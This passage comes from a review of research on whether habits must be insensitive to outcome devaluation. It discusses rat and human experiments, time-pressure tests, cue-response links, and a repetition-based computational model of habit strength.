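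These results make it hard to believe that the snack task creates strong habits in a day, but they do not show that failed devaluation explains all the persistence in the earlier studies. The correlations are modest, although they probably understate the relationship because single ratings are a rough measure. Even the students in the less sensitive cluster rated the loss-making outcome far below the other one, so most of them had understood the announcement. The experimenters also changed the reward and the devaluation method at the same time, and did not run a comparison group with snacks. They found that training made no difference, but their Bayesian analysis favoured this null result over the alternative by a factor of only 1.6, where 1 would be neutral.

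Buabang and colleagues made a similar change to Schwabe and Wolf's experiment on stress. In the original, people learned to make choices that brought them chocolate milk or orange juice and then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Stressed people kept choosing both drinks equally often, which seemed to show that stress makes people fall back on habits. But someone who is full and stressed might still find chocolate milk comforting. Buabang and colleagues spoiled one of the drinks with a harmless additive that tastes bad. They stressed half the participants by filming them with a hand in ice water, and these participants now chose the spoiled drink less often.

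Average desire for the spoiled drink fell from 79 to 28 on a scale of 100, so the devaluation had worked. Buabang and colleagues also delivered the drinks again after the extinction test, to see whether people avoided the spoiled one, and asked which symbol had produced which drink. Checks like these are the right reply to the objection. They matter most when a researcher wants to call particular individuals habitual, because average desire can fall even if some people's desire does not. Buabang and colleagues do not rule out that habit played a part in the original result. They allow that stress may promote habits only when the outcome is not too unpleasant.

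### A planner that ignores devaluation

With rats, it is easier to check whether the animal still wants the pellets, because the experimenter can offer it some in a consumption test. If a rat refuses the pellets but still presses the lever, habit seems to be the only explanation left.

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, found another way that insensitivity can arise without a habit. They simulated a rat that chooses every action by model-based planning, with no stimulus-response associations and no stored action values. After long training, the simulated rat kept pressing for pellets that it refused to eat.

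The explanation depends on how the simulated rat decides which experiences belong together. Someone who gets food poisoning from oysters on holiday may go on ordering them at a restaurant at home, where they have always been good. This person knows what ordering oysters brings and looks forward to it, but treats the bad experience as a fact about a different place. In the model, the different places are "latent causes", hidden situations that the learner infers from what it observes. The simulation works as follows:

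1. During training, the simulated rat presses the lever, gets a pellet and enjoys it. It keeps a record of what leads to what in this situation, which we can call A.
2. Pellets then appear without the lever, and illness follows. The simulated rat has to infer whether it is still in situation A or in a new situation, B.
3. If it infers A, the illness changes its record of what pellets lead to in A. If it infers B, it starts a new record and leaves the old one intact.
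4. In the test, the lever is back, so it infers that it is in A. It looks ahead from the lever to the pellet and from the pellet to whatever its record for A predicts.
5. In the consumption test, there is a pellet but no lever. This resembles the illness trials, so it uses what it learned there and refuses the pellet.

Longer training matters at the second step, where the learner weighs how well each situation explains the new events against a preference for situations that have explained many events before. The following calculation is much simplified and uses invented numbers. Situation A gets a weight equal to the number of training trials, and a new situation gets a weight of 0.1. An event that has never happened in a situation's n trials gets a probability of 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 for a new situation, where n is 0. The illness trials contain two such events, the missing lever and the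 illness.

| Explanation of an illness trial | Score after 30 training trials | Score after 60 training trials |
|---|---|---|
| Still situation A | 30 × 1/32 × 1/32 = 0.029 | 60 × 1/62 × 1/62 = 0.016 |
| New situation B | 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025 | 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025 |

After 30 trials, A has the higher score, so the illness changes what the learner expects from pellets at the lever. After 60 trials, the same events are so surprising in A that a new situation explains them better.

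Garrett and colleagues also compared 30 training trials with 60, running 20 simulations of each condition. After 30 trials, simulated rats that the pellets had made ill pressed the lever much less than controls. After 60, there was no reliable difference. The rats made ill refused the pellets in the consumption test after either amount of training. In Bouton's laboratory, real rats that had fallen ill in a different box from the one used for training kept pressing the lever, although they refused the pellets even in the training box. The model reproduces this finding.

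The simulated rat's pressing meets both conditions for goal-directed action, although its expectation is out of date. We cannot infer a habit from its persistence here, because the pellets have not lost their value in the situation where the test takes place, and the consumption test cannot reveal this.

A simulation shows that an explanation is possible, but real rats may work differently. Garrett and colleagues think animals probably do use simpler methods alongside planning. They also admit that their model has trouble with other tests of habit. A rat that has just eaten its fill is still full when it returns to the lever, so it can hardly treat its fullness as something that applies only elsewhere. If pressing the lever stops affecting the food, a planner that infers it is in a new situation has no reason to expect pressing to work there, so it should press less.

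The model therefore casts more doubt on the classic overtraining results, which come from rats with a taste aversion, because it explains the effects of that method best. In Manusky and colleagues' experiment, overtrained mice kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, and also when pressing delayed their drinks. An outdated belief about the drinks explains these two results together much less well. Using two methods of devaluation and a test that changes what the action does would address this objection better than adding rats to an experiment that uses only taste aversion.

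### Responses that were never habits

Animals also respond to signals for food when the response has no effect on whether food arrives, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated. Psychologists distinguish these Pavlovian responses from habits, which animals learn because a reward follows the action. According to Smith and Graybiel, Pavlovian responses tend to change as soon as the outcome changes in value, but they generally do not depend on whether the response affects the outcome.

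Insensitivity to contingency degradation or omission alone is not enough to infer a habit. Pigeons will keep pecking at a lit disc that signals grain even if each peck cancels the grain. They fail the test of whether they act on a belief that pecking brings grain, but the light may attract them only because they want the grain it predicts. The same kind of attraction might partly explain why a rat or mouse keeps returning to a lever.

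Some Pavlovian responses also resist devaluation. In one series of experiments, volunteers learned that some pictures came before a video of a snack arriving on the left of a screen, and others before one arriving on the right. After they had eaten their fill of the snack, their pupils reacted less to the pictures, but they still looked towards the side where it was due. The unchanged gaze is another null result, from groups of about 20 people. But the pupil change shows that the devaluation had worked, and that one picture can prompt both a sensitive and an insensitive response in the same person.

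Defenders can answer that the criterion was meant only for instrumental actions, which an animal has learned because of their results. That excludes the gaze, since no one was ever rewarded with a snack for looking left. But it also means that insensitivity cannot identify a habit by itself, because an experimenter first has to show that the action is instrumental. When a rat approaches a lever whose appearance has often preceded food, showing this takes a separate experiment.

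### Can anyone rule out a hidden goal?

After an experimenter has devalued the pellets, the points and the pleasure of a film, a critic can still propose that the behaviour serves another goal. Wood and colleagues object that this makes it impossible in practice to refute the claim that all behaviour has a goal. De Houwer largely agrees, and writes that if further studies do not support a proposed goal, researchers should accept that the behaviour is habitual and not insist on an "irrefutable claim" that some goal must be behind it.

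Wood and colleagues also cite attempts to find such goals. In one experiment, hungry people who had practised choosing carrots kept choosing them when they could have had M&M's, whatever their implicit attitudes to the two foods. In another, a standard method of influencing people's unconscious goals for how loudly to speak had no effect on people who habitually spoke loudly in a particular setting. These experiments make particular explanations less likely, but they cannot exclude every unconscious goal. In the second, as in the devaluation test, the evidence for a habit is that an intervention made no difference. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied that Wood and colleagues had been ambiguous about what they meant by habits.

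Experimenters can show that an action had a goal by finding the goal. If they test for several goals and find none, the action may still have had one they didn't test for, so their results neither refute the claim that it had a goal nor prove that it had none. If a habit is defined as an action without a goal, evidence can therefore support the claim that an action is a habit but never establish it.

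This is less damaging than it sounds, because scientists accept many claims of this kind once enough serious attempts to refute them have failed. A proposed goal should predict something new. De Houwer and colleagues' explanation of the fruit game predicted that changing the value of points would change players' behaviour. The cinema explanation could be tested in the same way. If regular popcorn eaters eat stale popcorn because they want a complete evening at the cinema, they should eat less of it when something else, such as their favourite sweets, would complete the evening just as well. If they ate as much as before, a critic could still propose another goal, but would need some evidence for it.

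## Whether a habit must be insensitive to outcomes

Some actions persist for reasons unrelated to habit. Conversely, a habit may give way as soon as its outcome loses value. The driver who goes straight on at the junction on a free Saturday may be an example. Years of repetition may have left him with a tendency to turn that he overrides too easily to notice. Psychologists have had to take this possibility seriously because extra training, which should strengthen habits, has often made no difference to how people respond to devaluation.

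### Training that made no difference

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in people by training them for longer. One was the experiment with foot pedals and shocks, and a second replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises. In a third, people pressed keys to earn pictures of coins, some of which later lost them points. The last two repeated Tricomi and colleagues' experiment with snacks.

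| Task | People | Less training | More training | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Avoiding noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
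| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

A Bayes factor above 1 favours the view that training made no difference to people's sensitivity, and a factor below 1 favours an effect. None of these factors is strong evidence either way. The noise experiment gives slight evidence of an effect, but the pattern is odd, because people who had 96 trials per cue were if anything more sensitive to devaluation than people who had 48.

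In every experiment, people as a group responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% on average and their responses to the other signal by only 2%. The Amsterdam group then took a faster test, in which each cue stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds and they had to respond only for the snack they preferred. They pressed for that snack on about 22 of 27 occasions and for the other on fewer than 3, whether they had trained for one day or three.

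Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, repeated the snack experiment with 306 people, in five samples at four laboratories. In all five samples, people pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, and the amount of training did not significantly change this in any sample. The researchers then combined their data with data from Tricomi's and de Wit's groups. The standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after one day of training and 0.41 after three, a difference in the expected direction that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

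Pool and colleagues sorted the 306 people into two clusters, with 212 in the one they called insensitive and 94 in the sensitive one. The insensitive cluster included 68% of the people trained for one day and 71% of those trained for three, which fits their view that a single day is enough to create a habit. Among the 199 people who completed questionnaires, longer training did reduce sensitivity in those who reported little anxiety and worry. This finding was exploratory, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked for the same effect in their experiment with money but did not find it.

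Their other results suggest that some people in the large cluster still wanted the snack. Did the people who responded to devaluation, even after thousands of presses, have no habit, or did they have one that the test missed?

Perhaps the training was too short or too concentrated. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that laboratories usually train people in a few dense sessions in unfamiliar surroundings, while everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar ones. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. If so, the results don't count against the outcome criterion, because the experimenters had not yet produced a habit.

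People may have formed habits and then overridden them. De Wit and colleagues raise this possibility to explain an earlier study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, after longer training, made more needless responses to avoid a shock than healthy people did. Both groups may have acquired the same habit, with only the healthy people able to hold it back. If so, a person can have a habit and still pass the devaluation test, so insensitivity to outcomes is not necessary for habit.

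### A response prepared and then overridden

The second reading depends on separating the formation of a habit from its expression. Repetition might build an S-R association, and the cue might then prepare the response every time the cue appears, even if the response does not always follow.

In Perez and Dickinson's model of the rat experiments, devaluation removes the goal-directed part of the response and leaves the habitual part, h, so a stronger habit must produce more pressing. But a person who knows that pressing now costs money may not only lose a reason to press but also actively hold back, which the model does not allow for. We can represent this control by subtracting a quantity c, so the remaining tendency to press is h − c, or zero if c is larger than h. Suppose training raises h from 2 to 6 while c is 8. The habit has tripled in strength, but the person does not press in either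 case. To see the difference, an experimenter would have to reduce c below 6.

One way to do this is to hurry people, on the assumption that a cue prepares a practised response faster than a person can work out which response is now right. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did this in an experiment that *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises. One group practised matching four pictures to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other practised only until they had learned the pairs, after about 40 trials. Everyone then learned that two pictures had swapped keys.

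People had to press a key in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones, and the picture appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone. The experimenters therefore controlled how long each person had to prepare, rather than letting people choose when to respond. When they had little time to prepare, people with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than people with almost no practice. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Rafei and colleagues put the critical window for these errors at roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, and report that several later studies have reproduced the effect of preparation time.

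This is the best evidence for masked habits, because the effect of training that was missing from so many devaluation experiments appeared as soon as people had to hurry. But Hardwick's group changed which key was correct and did not devalue the outcome, since people wanted to answer correctly throughout. This is closer to breaking the link between an action and its outcome than to devaluing the outcome. A defender of the criterion could say that the errors people made when hurried still meet it, because they kept pressing a key that no longer got them what they wanted.

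That description fits behaviour at 400 milliseconds, but at 900 milliseconds the same person sees the same picture and presses the new key. It would be strange to say that they had a habit on one trial but not the next because the picture appeared half a second earlier. If the S-R association is present on both trials, it can exist while behaviour follows the person's goal.

Other tasks have revealed effects of extra practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a reliable effect of overtraining in a maze task, even when the experimenters left out the earlier stages and presented only the arms of the maze. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* compares highly practised responses with less practised ones. When devaluation required people to switch to a different response, they became slower and less accurate, relative to training,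 on the highly practised ones. A slow but correct switch illustrates what the masking argument predicts. An experimenter who counts only responses would see goal-directed behaviour, because the action changes when its outcome loses value, but the delay suggests that the old response interfered.

### Two tests after the same training

If hurrying people reveals habits when the correct response changes, it should also reveal them after devaluation. Rafei and colleagues tested this by giving two groups the same six days of training and then giving each group a different test. People learned whether to contact each of four organisations, shown on screen as coloured buildings, by telephone or by bicycle. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. Each person completed 1,440 trials.

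The experimenters then told 29 people that Sam was bored of one kind of picture and that they should stop responding to the two buildings that led to it. For the other 28, the preferred method of contact changed for two of the buildings. They had to get more than 80% right on the new arrangement, with no time pressure, before going on. Both groups then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response, which they made in time with a tone.

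The remapping group behaved as Hardwick's participants had. In the shortest time window, they responded correctly about 89% of the time to unchanged buildings and 64% of the time to changed ones. The rate of old responses fell by 19 percentage points in the next window and by 28 in the longest. With only two possible responses, the wrong key for a changed building was always the old key, so some of these errors must have been guesses. But guessing would have affected all the buildings, and people were much more accurate on the unchanged ones.

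In the devaluation group, old responses rose by 4 to 7 points when people had more time. Much of this rise came from two people who seem to have done the opposite of what the instructions asked, and without them it was significant in only one time window. Even so, nothing suggested that people pressed for unwanted pictures because they were in a hurry.

The devaluation test has a weakness under time pressure. The correct response to a devalued picture is to do nothing, which is also what people tend to do when they aren't ready. In the shortest time window, people failed to respond on about 21% of trials even when the picture was still valuable. To account for this, Rafei and colleagues calculated an index equal to one minus the difference between the rates of pressing for valued and devalued pictures. Someone with plenty of time might press on 80% of valued trials and 15% of devalued ones,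 which gives an index of 1 − (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.35. If hurrying reduces these rates to 70% and 10%, the index rises to 0.40, although the person now presses less often for the devalued picture.

The remapping index works similarly, using correct responses to unchanged buildings and old responses to changed ones. The values below come from Rafei and colleagues' estimates.

| Preparation time in seconds | Index in remapping | Index in devaluation |
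|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Both indices fell when people had more time, which Rafei and colleagues take as a sign of less habit. The devaluation index fell far less, and its fall is harder to interpret. Between the shortest and longest windows, people's failures to respond for valued pictures dropped by about 6 percentage points, while their failures to respond for devalued pictures hardly changed. Almost the whole difference between the two windows therefore comes from people responding more for valued pictures. This difference shows a decline in habit only if being hurried made people equally reluctant to respond for both kinds of picture, and that reluctance hid some habitual presses.

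The devaluation index was still 0.32 when people had more than a second to prepare, so lack of time can't be the main reason for this result. Some people may not have known which picture they were working for. On a test of which building led to which kind of picture, scores fell from 93% on the first day to 79% after training. The experimenters retrained everyone until they got the answers right, but people who had scored lower before retraining still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued pictures, at least when the two contrary participants were left out. Rafei and colleagues also didn't check whether people had stopped wanting the picture Sam was bored of, and it isn't obvious why people would have cared about Sam's boredom.

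Rafei and colleagues point out that the loss of knowledge could be part of forming a habit, if people stop keeping track of an outcome once the response is well practised. A defender of the criterion could welcome this, because an action that no longer depends on knowledge of its outcome fails the belief condition for goal-directed action. But someone who presses because they wrongly remember that the blue building leads to landscapes is acting on a belief, and the test cannot distinguish this person from someone who presses without thinking of pictures at all.

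Unlike Hardwick's experiment, the comparison also cannot show that training caused the early errors, because everyone trained for six days. The two groups were recruited separately as well. But the comparison does show fairly clearly that the choice of test affects how much habit an experimenter finds after identical training. The same is true of two other measures of human habit, which were reliable but unrelated to each other. Habit may interfere more with replacing an old response than with withholding it. Du and Haith (2025), whose work Rafei and colleagues discuss, found that extra practice made people worse at withholding responses only when pairs such as A with 1 and B with 2 had been learned long before the experiment.

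### When control is worth the effort

In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) argue that insensitivity to outcomes was never a property of habits, but reflects how the mind decides whether to control them. This goes further than saying that control can hide a habit. One of their examples is a man who drinks a beer every evening after work and one day takes a gulp of the wrong brand. If the beer is slightly worse than usual, he may well finish it because stopping himself is more trouble than it is worth, but if it is foul, he pours it away. On their view, he may have the same habit in both cases.

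Their explanation uses a theory on which people weigh the benefit of control against the effort it takes:

expected value of control = expected payoff from control − cost of the effort

If stopping takes the man 3 units of effort and finishing the beer would reduce his pleasure by 2 units, he finishes it. If finishing it would reduce his pleasure by 10, he stops. An experimenter who devalued his beer slightly would conclude that he had a habit, but one who ruined it would conclude that he didn't. This fits well with Buabang and colleagues' suggestion that stress promotes habits only when the outcome is not too unpleasant.

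Eder and Dignath's evidence comes from experiments on how signals for a reward affect actions that earn it. In one of their own studies, people learned which symbols went with red or yellow lemonade and, separately, which keys earned each drink. Seeing the symbol for a drink then made them press more for that drink. The experimenters made one lemonade taste bad with an additive. When people had to drink what they earned straight after each block of trials, the bad-tasting lemonade's symbol no longer had this effect. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the effect disappeared at first but returned in the second block.

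Milder devaluation often leaves such effects intact. In another group's experiment, smokers who had just had a cigarette wanted tobacco less and worked less for it, but cues for tobacco raised their responding as much as before. Eder and Dignath also found that making a fictitious currency worthless weakened the effect of its cue, while doubling a currency's value did not strengthen it. If a cue's effect depended on the outcome's value, it should have changed in all these cases. Eder and Dignath conclude that the tendency to respond to the cue does not depend on the outcome's value, and that people suppress it when the outcome is bad enough to justify the effort.

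That reading is plausible, but these cue effects are not habits in the usual sense. People had never pressed the keys while the symbols were present, so they could not have learned a direct link between symbol and key press. The symbol seems to bring the lemonade to mind, which then prompts the action that earns it. Eder and Dignath accept that rote S-R learning cannot explain this. Their argument applies to habits only if people control habits and these cue effects in the same way, which the experiments do not test.

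They also admit that they fitted the theory to results they already had. The theory does make a new prediction, that cue effects should return when control becomes harder, even if the outcome is very unpleasant. Hardwick's experiment offers some indirect support, if hurrying makes control harder. A test that varied both the unpleasantness of the outcome and the difficulty of control would be much better.

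### Habits learned without reward

Another objection is that some habits have no reward to devalue. Giesen, Schmidt and Rothermund (2020), in *The Law of Recency*, asked people to press one of four keys to identify the colour of printed words. The words' meanings were irrelevant, but each word appeared more often in two of the colours than in the other two. In the second experiment, where the common combinations were four times as frequent as the rare ones, people responded about 9 milliseconds faster to the common ones. Nobody had told them about the pattern or rewarded them for using it.

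Giesen and colleagues regard this as a habit that people acquired through repetition alone. In some computational models, habits also form through repetition alone. They argue that outcome devaluation is "not a necessary criterion" for habit, because it can be applied directly only to behaviour that has been linked to rewards. Their evidence for a habit is that the words influenced people automatically. The pattern was complicated and hard to notice, and people had only a second to respond.

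This is a small effect to base a definition on. It also vanished when the researchers took into account which key people had pressed the last time they saw the same word. They see this as evidence that habits come from retrieving the most recent episode, so they speak of a law of recency. But an influence that depends on the last occasion, and that faded after six or seven trials in this experiment, is very different from what most people mean by a habit. The first experiment also offered a reward, a chocolate bar or an ice cream voucher, to people who were fast and accurate enough. An experimenter could remove that reward and see whether people still named the colours, although this would test the deliberate response and not the small influence of the words.

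Suppose, though, that someone does acquire a strong habit purely by repetition, such as always putting the left shoe on first. The devaluation test can't be applied, because the person never wanted anything in particular from the order. That doesn't make the habit sensitive to outcomes. Giesen and colleagues include independence from goals among the features of automatic behaviour, and say that learning a response without reward already establishes its independence from reward. Their objection is therefore a reason not to require every habit to fail a devaluation test, but a much weaker reason to reject the idea that habits do not depend on their outcomes. An experimenter could still test that idea by giving the person a reason to start with the right shoe and seeing whether they still put the left one on first.

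### Hidden habits and how to test for them

Defenders of the criterion reasonably worry that claims about habit are hard to refute if a habit never has to be visible when it conflicts with a goal. If longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation, believers in habit can say that it strengthened the habit, and if it makes no difference, they can say that goal-directed control hid the habit. The unconscious goals that critics propose to explain persistent behaviour are just as hard to refute. Anyone who proposes a hidden habit or a hidden goal should say when it would appear, and should give up the proposal if it doesn't.

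In de Wit's last experiment, each cue stayed on the screen for only 800 milliseconds, and people trained for three days still made no more errors than people trained for one. The longer training may have built a stronger habit that people suppressed despite this time pressure. Hardwick's groups differed only when people had less than 600 milliseconds, so 800 may have been long enough to stop the response. This explanation would be ad hoc without Hardwick's independent measurement. It predicts that limiting preparation to 400 milliseconds in the snack task would make people with three days of training slip more often than people with one. If several careful experiments found no difference, the claim that the longer training gave people strong hidden habits would be very hard to defend.

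Vázquez-Millán and colleagues add that a valid measure of habit must be able to track how a habit grows with training. Errors made under time pressure are not enough to show a habit, because people also make them with things they have barely learned. By this standard, Hardwick's result is good evidence for a habit. The devaluation results of Rafei and colleagues are not, because they come from a single amount of training and show barely any effect of time pressure.

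A defender can also relax the criterion. After an outcome loses value, the habit would need to persist only under some conditions, such as haste, distraction or tiredness, or at least make the alternative slower. This would count Hardwick's participants as having a habit even on the trials they got right. It would also make the driver's Saturday journey easier to study. If he has a habit of turning towards the office, he should sometimes drift into the turning lane when a passenger is talking to him, or brake a little before going straight on. If he never does either, even when distracted after years of the same commute, there is little reason to think the junction prompts him to turn.

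## Habit as a response triggered by a cue

Many psychologists define habit by its trigger, so that a person has a habit when a cue prompts a response through a learned link that contains no representation of the outcome. The sight of the junction prompts the driver to turn, and his expectation of reaching the office plays no part. If the junction still prompts him to turn on a free Saturday, these psychologists would say that he has the habit even when he goes straight on.

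The idea that a habit is a response triggered by a cue goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in the 1890s. He shut a hungry cat in a cage with food in view outside, and the cat could get out by an action such as pulling a string or pressing a lever. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes how the cat at first clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out, but escaped faster over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that escaping strengthened the link between the cage and the action, but that the cat never learned that the action led to escape.

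Psychologists who accept this definition disagree about how the link forms. In *Habits and Model-Free Control*, Melnikoff summarises a common modern view that repetition forms the link and reward affects how quickly it forms. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) went further and proposed a model in which habits need no reward.

### Cues for goal-directed actions

An action can depend on a cue without being a habit. Someone who wants bread goes into a bakery when there is an "open" sign in the window and walks past when there isn't. The sign determines whether they go in, but only because it indicates that they can get bread there. If they had plenty of bread at home, they would ignore the sign.

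A cue can also prompt an action by bringing the action's outcome to mind. Rescorla (1994), in *Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, trained rats to poke their noses into an opening while a light or a noise was on. Poking earned pellets during one cue and sugar solution during the other. In separate sessions without the cues, the rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for the other. Rescorla then made one food disgusting to them, and turned on the light and the noise while the lever or the chain was available. Each cue increased the response that had earned the food signalled by that cue. The increase was about as large for the disgusting food as for the other.

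The cue's effect in this experiment survives devaluation, as an S-R habit should. But the rats had never pressed the lever or pulled the chain while the light or noise was on, so they could not have learned a direct link between cue and response. The cue must have brought a food to mind, and the food the response, much as the lemonade symbols did for the people in Eder and Dignath's experiment. A response that depends on a cue and persists after devaluation may therefore not be an S-R habit.

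An experimenter can separate these possibilities by training an animal with two cues and two responses that all lead to the same food.

| How the cue works | Does each cue favour its own response? | Does devaluing the food reduce the response? |
|---|---|---|
| It evokes the response directly | Yes | No |
| It brings the food to mind, which prompts any response that earns it | No, because both cues signal the same food | No, in Rescorla's experiments |
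| It indicates which response will earn the food | Yes | Yes |

A cue would provide positive evidence for an S-R habit if it made an animal choose one response over another that had earned the same food, and continued to do so when the animal no longer wanted that food.

### Evidence that the link exists

Colwill (1994) looked for the link itself by a more roundabout method. Her rats went through four stages, which Watson and colleagues describe:

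1. While a light was on, poking the nose into a hole earned a food. While a tone was on, pulling a handle earned the same food.
2. With neither cue on, the rats learned two new responses. Pressing a lever earned sucrose, and pulling a chain earned polycose, another carbohydrate.
3. Still without the cues, nose poking now earned sucrose and handle pulling earned polycose.
4. In the test, the light or the tone came on while the rats had only the lever and the chain.

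The light selectively affected lever pressing, and the tone chain pulling. This is surprising because the rats had never experienced the light together with either the lever or sucrose. The only connection was nose poking, which they had done in the light and which later earned sucrose. So the light must have reminded the rats of nose poking, which reminded them of sucrose, and the thought of sucrose affected the response that earned it. If the light had only reminded the rats of the food from the first stage, it should not have affected lever pressing more than chain pulling, since both nose poking and handle pulling had earned that food.

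This is strong evidence that rats learn a link between a cue and a response, but it is not evidence of a habit, because the rats' behaviour in the test depended on a chain of associations that included an outcome. It also does not show that the link controlled their nose poking during training.

Experiments with people suggest that such links form very easily. In *Roles of context in acquisition of human instrumental learning* (Gámez, León and Rosas, 2016), students played a computer game in which they defended beaches from attack. In one experiment, a different key worked on each of two beaches, and both keys destroyed the same kind of attacker. After only three training trials with each signal, the researchers found evidence of a link between each beach and its key. They also found links between the beaches and the outcome, and between the beaches and the signals, in other experiments.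 They suggest that people may learn all these links together and that the test conditions determine which of them affects behaviour.

Nobody would call a response a habit after three trials, so to pick out habits, the cue definition has to require a link strong enough to produce the response, at least when nothing opposes it. An experiment by Gámez and Rosas, in *Associations in human instrumental conditioning*, comes closer to meeting this requirement. They changed the outcome to one that none of the learned responses suited, and people still gave the response they had learned for each cue. Watson and colleagues think direct evidence for stimulus-response links is otherwise hard to find.

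### Two signals, two levers and one kind of pellet

Turner and Balleine used 20 rats in an experiment of the kind set out in the table above. Two levers were available throughout. One earned sugar pellets during a steady light with background noise, and the other earned the same pellets during a flashing light with a clicking sound. Each signal lasted two minutes and came on six times a session. Pressing the wrong lever, or either lever between signals, earned nothing. The pellets came on interval schedules, which averaged 15 seconds for three sessions and 30 seconds for another three. Ten rats then received lithium chloride injections after eating the pellets, and the other ten received harmless salt solution.

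In the extinction test, both groups pressed the lever that matched the signal far more than the other one. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed about as much as rats without one. When the levers delivered pellets again, the averse rats pressed less and left more pellets uneaten, which showed that the devaluation had worked.

The rats' choice of lever answers some objections to the ordinary devaluation test. A rat that is confused or trying things out may press as much as it did before devaluation, but it has no reason to prefer the lever that matches the signal. The thought of pellets cannot explain the preference either, because both levers had produced them.

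A second experiment, with 23 rats, began in the same way, but in the last three training sessions Turner and Balleine made one of the signals unreliable, so that pressing earned nothing half the times it came on. The averse rats again pressed about as much as the others during the reliable signal, but they pressed the matching lever less during the unreliable one.

All the rats still preferred the matching lever during the unreliable signal, though less strongly than during the reliable one. Their choice of lever depended on the signal, but their pressing also depended on whether they wanted the pellets. Turner and Balleine suggest that the unreliable signal had become linked to the whole relation between lever and pellet. Without the devaluation, the rats' behaviour during this signal would have looked like a weaker version of their habit during the reliable one. Control by a cue is therefore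 not enough to identify a habit, even when the cue selects a specific response.

The evidence has some gaps. The insensitivity is still a null result, and in the first experiment it came from only ten rats in each group. In the second, Turner and Balleine report the effect of devaluation separately for each signal, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison between the signals. They also point out that lithium chloride may have spoiled the taste of the pellets while the rats were pressing for something else about them, such as relief from hunger. The pressing might then have had a goal that the devaluation did not affect.

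Labrecque, Lee and Wood tried to measure the strength of the link on its own in people, in *Measuring context–response associations that drive habits*. Participants practised a multi-step sushi-making task, then took a test of how strongly they associated the task's cues with the responses. More practice produced stronger associations. People with stronger associations did better when they had to repeat the task without instructions while something else occupied their minds, and practice had not made them more motivated. These results are what an S-R link should produce. But the practised responses also served people's goals, so the outcome criterion could not classify them as habits without a further test.

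### Repetition in place of reward

The model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig gives the cue-response link a precise form, which is easiest to see next to model-free learning. A model-free learner stores a value, Q, for each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves Q part of the way towards the reward it received:

Q becomes Q + α(R − Q)

R is the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, gives the corresponding rule for habit strength, H, in the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig:

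H becomes H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the animal performs the action in that situation and 0 if it does something else. The rule is the same except that the action replaces the reward.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a rat has never pressed a lever, so H is 0. The first press raises H by 0.1 × (1 − 0), to 0.1. The second raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1), to 0.19. After n presses in a row, H is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.88 after 20 presses, whatever the presses earned. Q would also reach 0.88 if every press earned a reward worth 1, but it would differ from H if the rewards were different.

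| What happens | Stored value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 presses, each earning a pellet worth 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses that earn nothing | 0 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses for good pellets, then 20 for disgusting pellets worth −1 | −0.77 | 0.99 |
| 20 presses for good pellets, then 20 occasions when the rat does something else | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Pressing for disgusting pellets lowers the stored value but strengthens the habit further. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else in the same situation. Shenhav said in an interview for The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019) that if habits do not depend on value, changing the value of the outcome is not enough, and the person has to relearn the behaviour itself. Ludvig traced the idea that habits form through repetition to Thorndike, who proposed a "law of exercise", which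 says that animals tend to repeat what they have done, as well as his much better known law about reward.

The equations also show why Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig object to treating model-free learning as habit. A rat that relied on Q would ignore devaluation at first, but it would still learn from reward. If pressing began to delay its food, Q would fall, and the rat should learn to leave the lever alone. Collingwood notes that model-free learning therefore has trouble explaining why animals keep pressing when it no longer helps them, whereas H is unaffected by what pressing earns.

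### How the model balances habits and goals

Repetition alone cannot explain why, in the 1983 experiment, the rats that pressed faster were the ones that stayed sensitive to devaluation. The model therefore also has a goal-directed part, which keeps track of how much of each kind of reward an action brings and adjusts at once when the animal's needs change. An "arbiter" sets the balance between the two. Leaving out some scaling constants, the drive to perform an action is

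drive = w × H + (1 − w) × G

where G is the present worth of what the action brings and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The stronger the drive, the more likely the animal is to perform the action.

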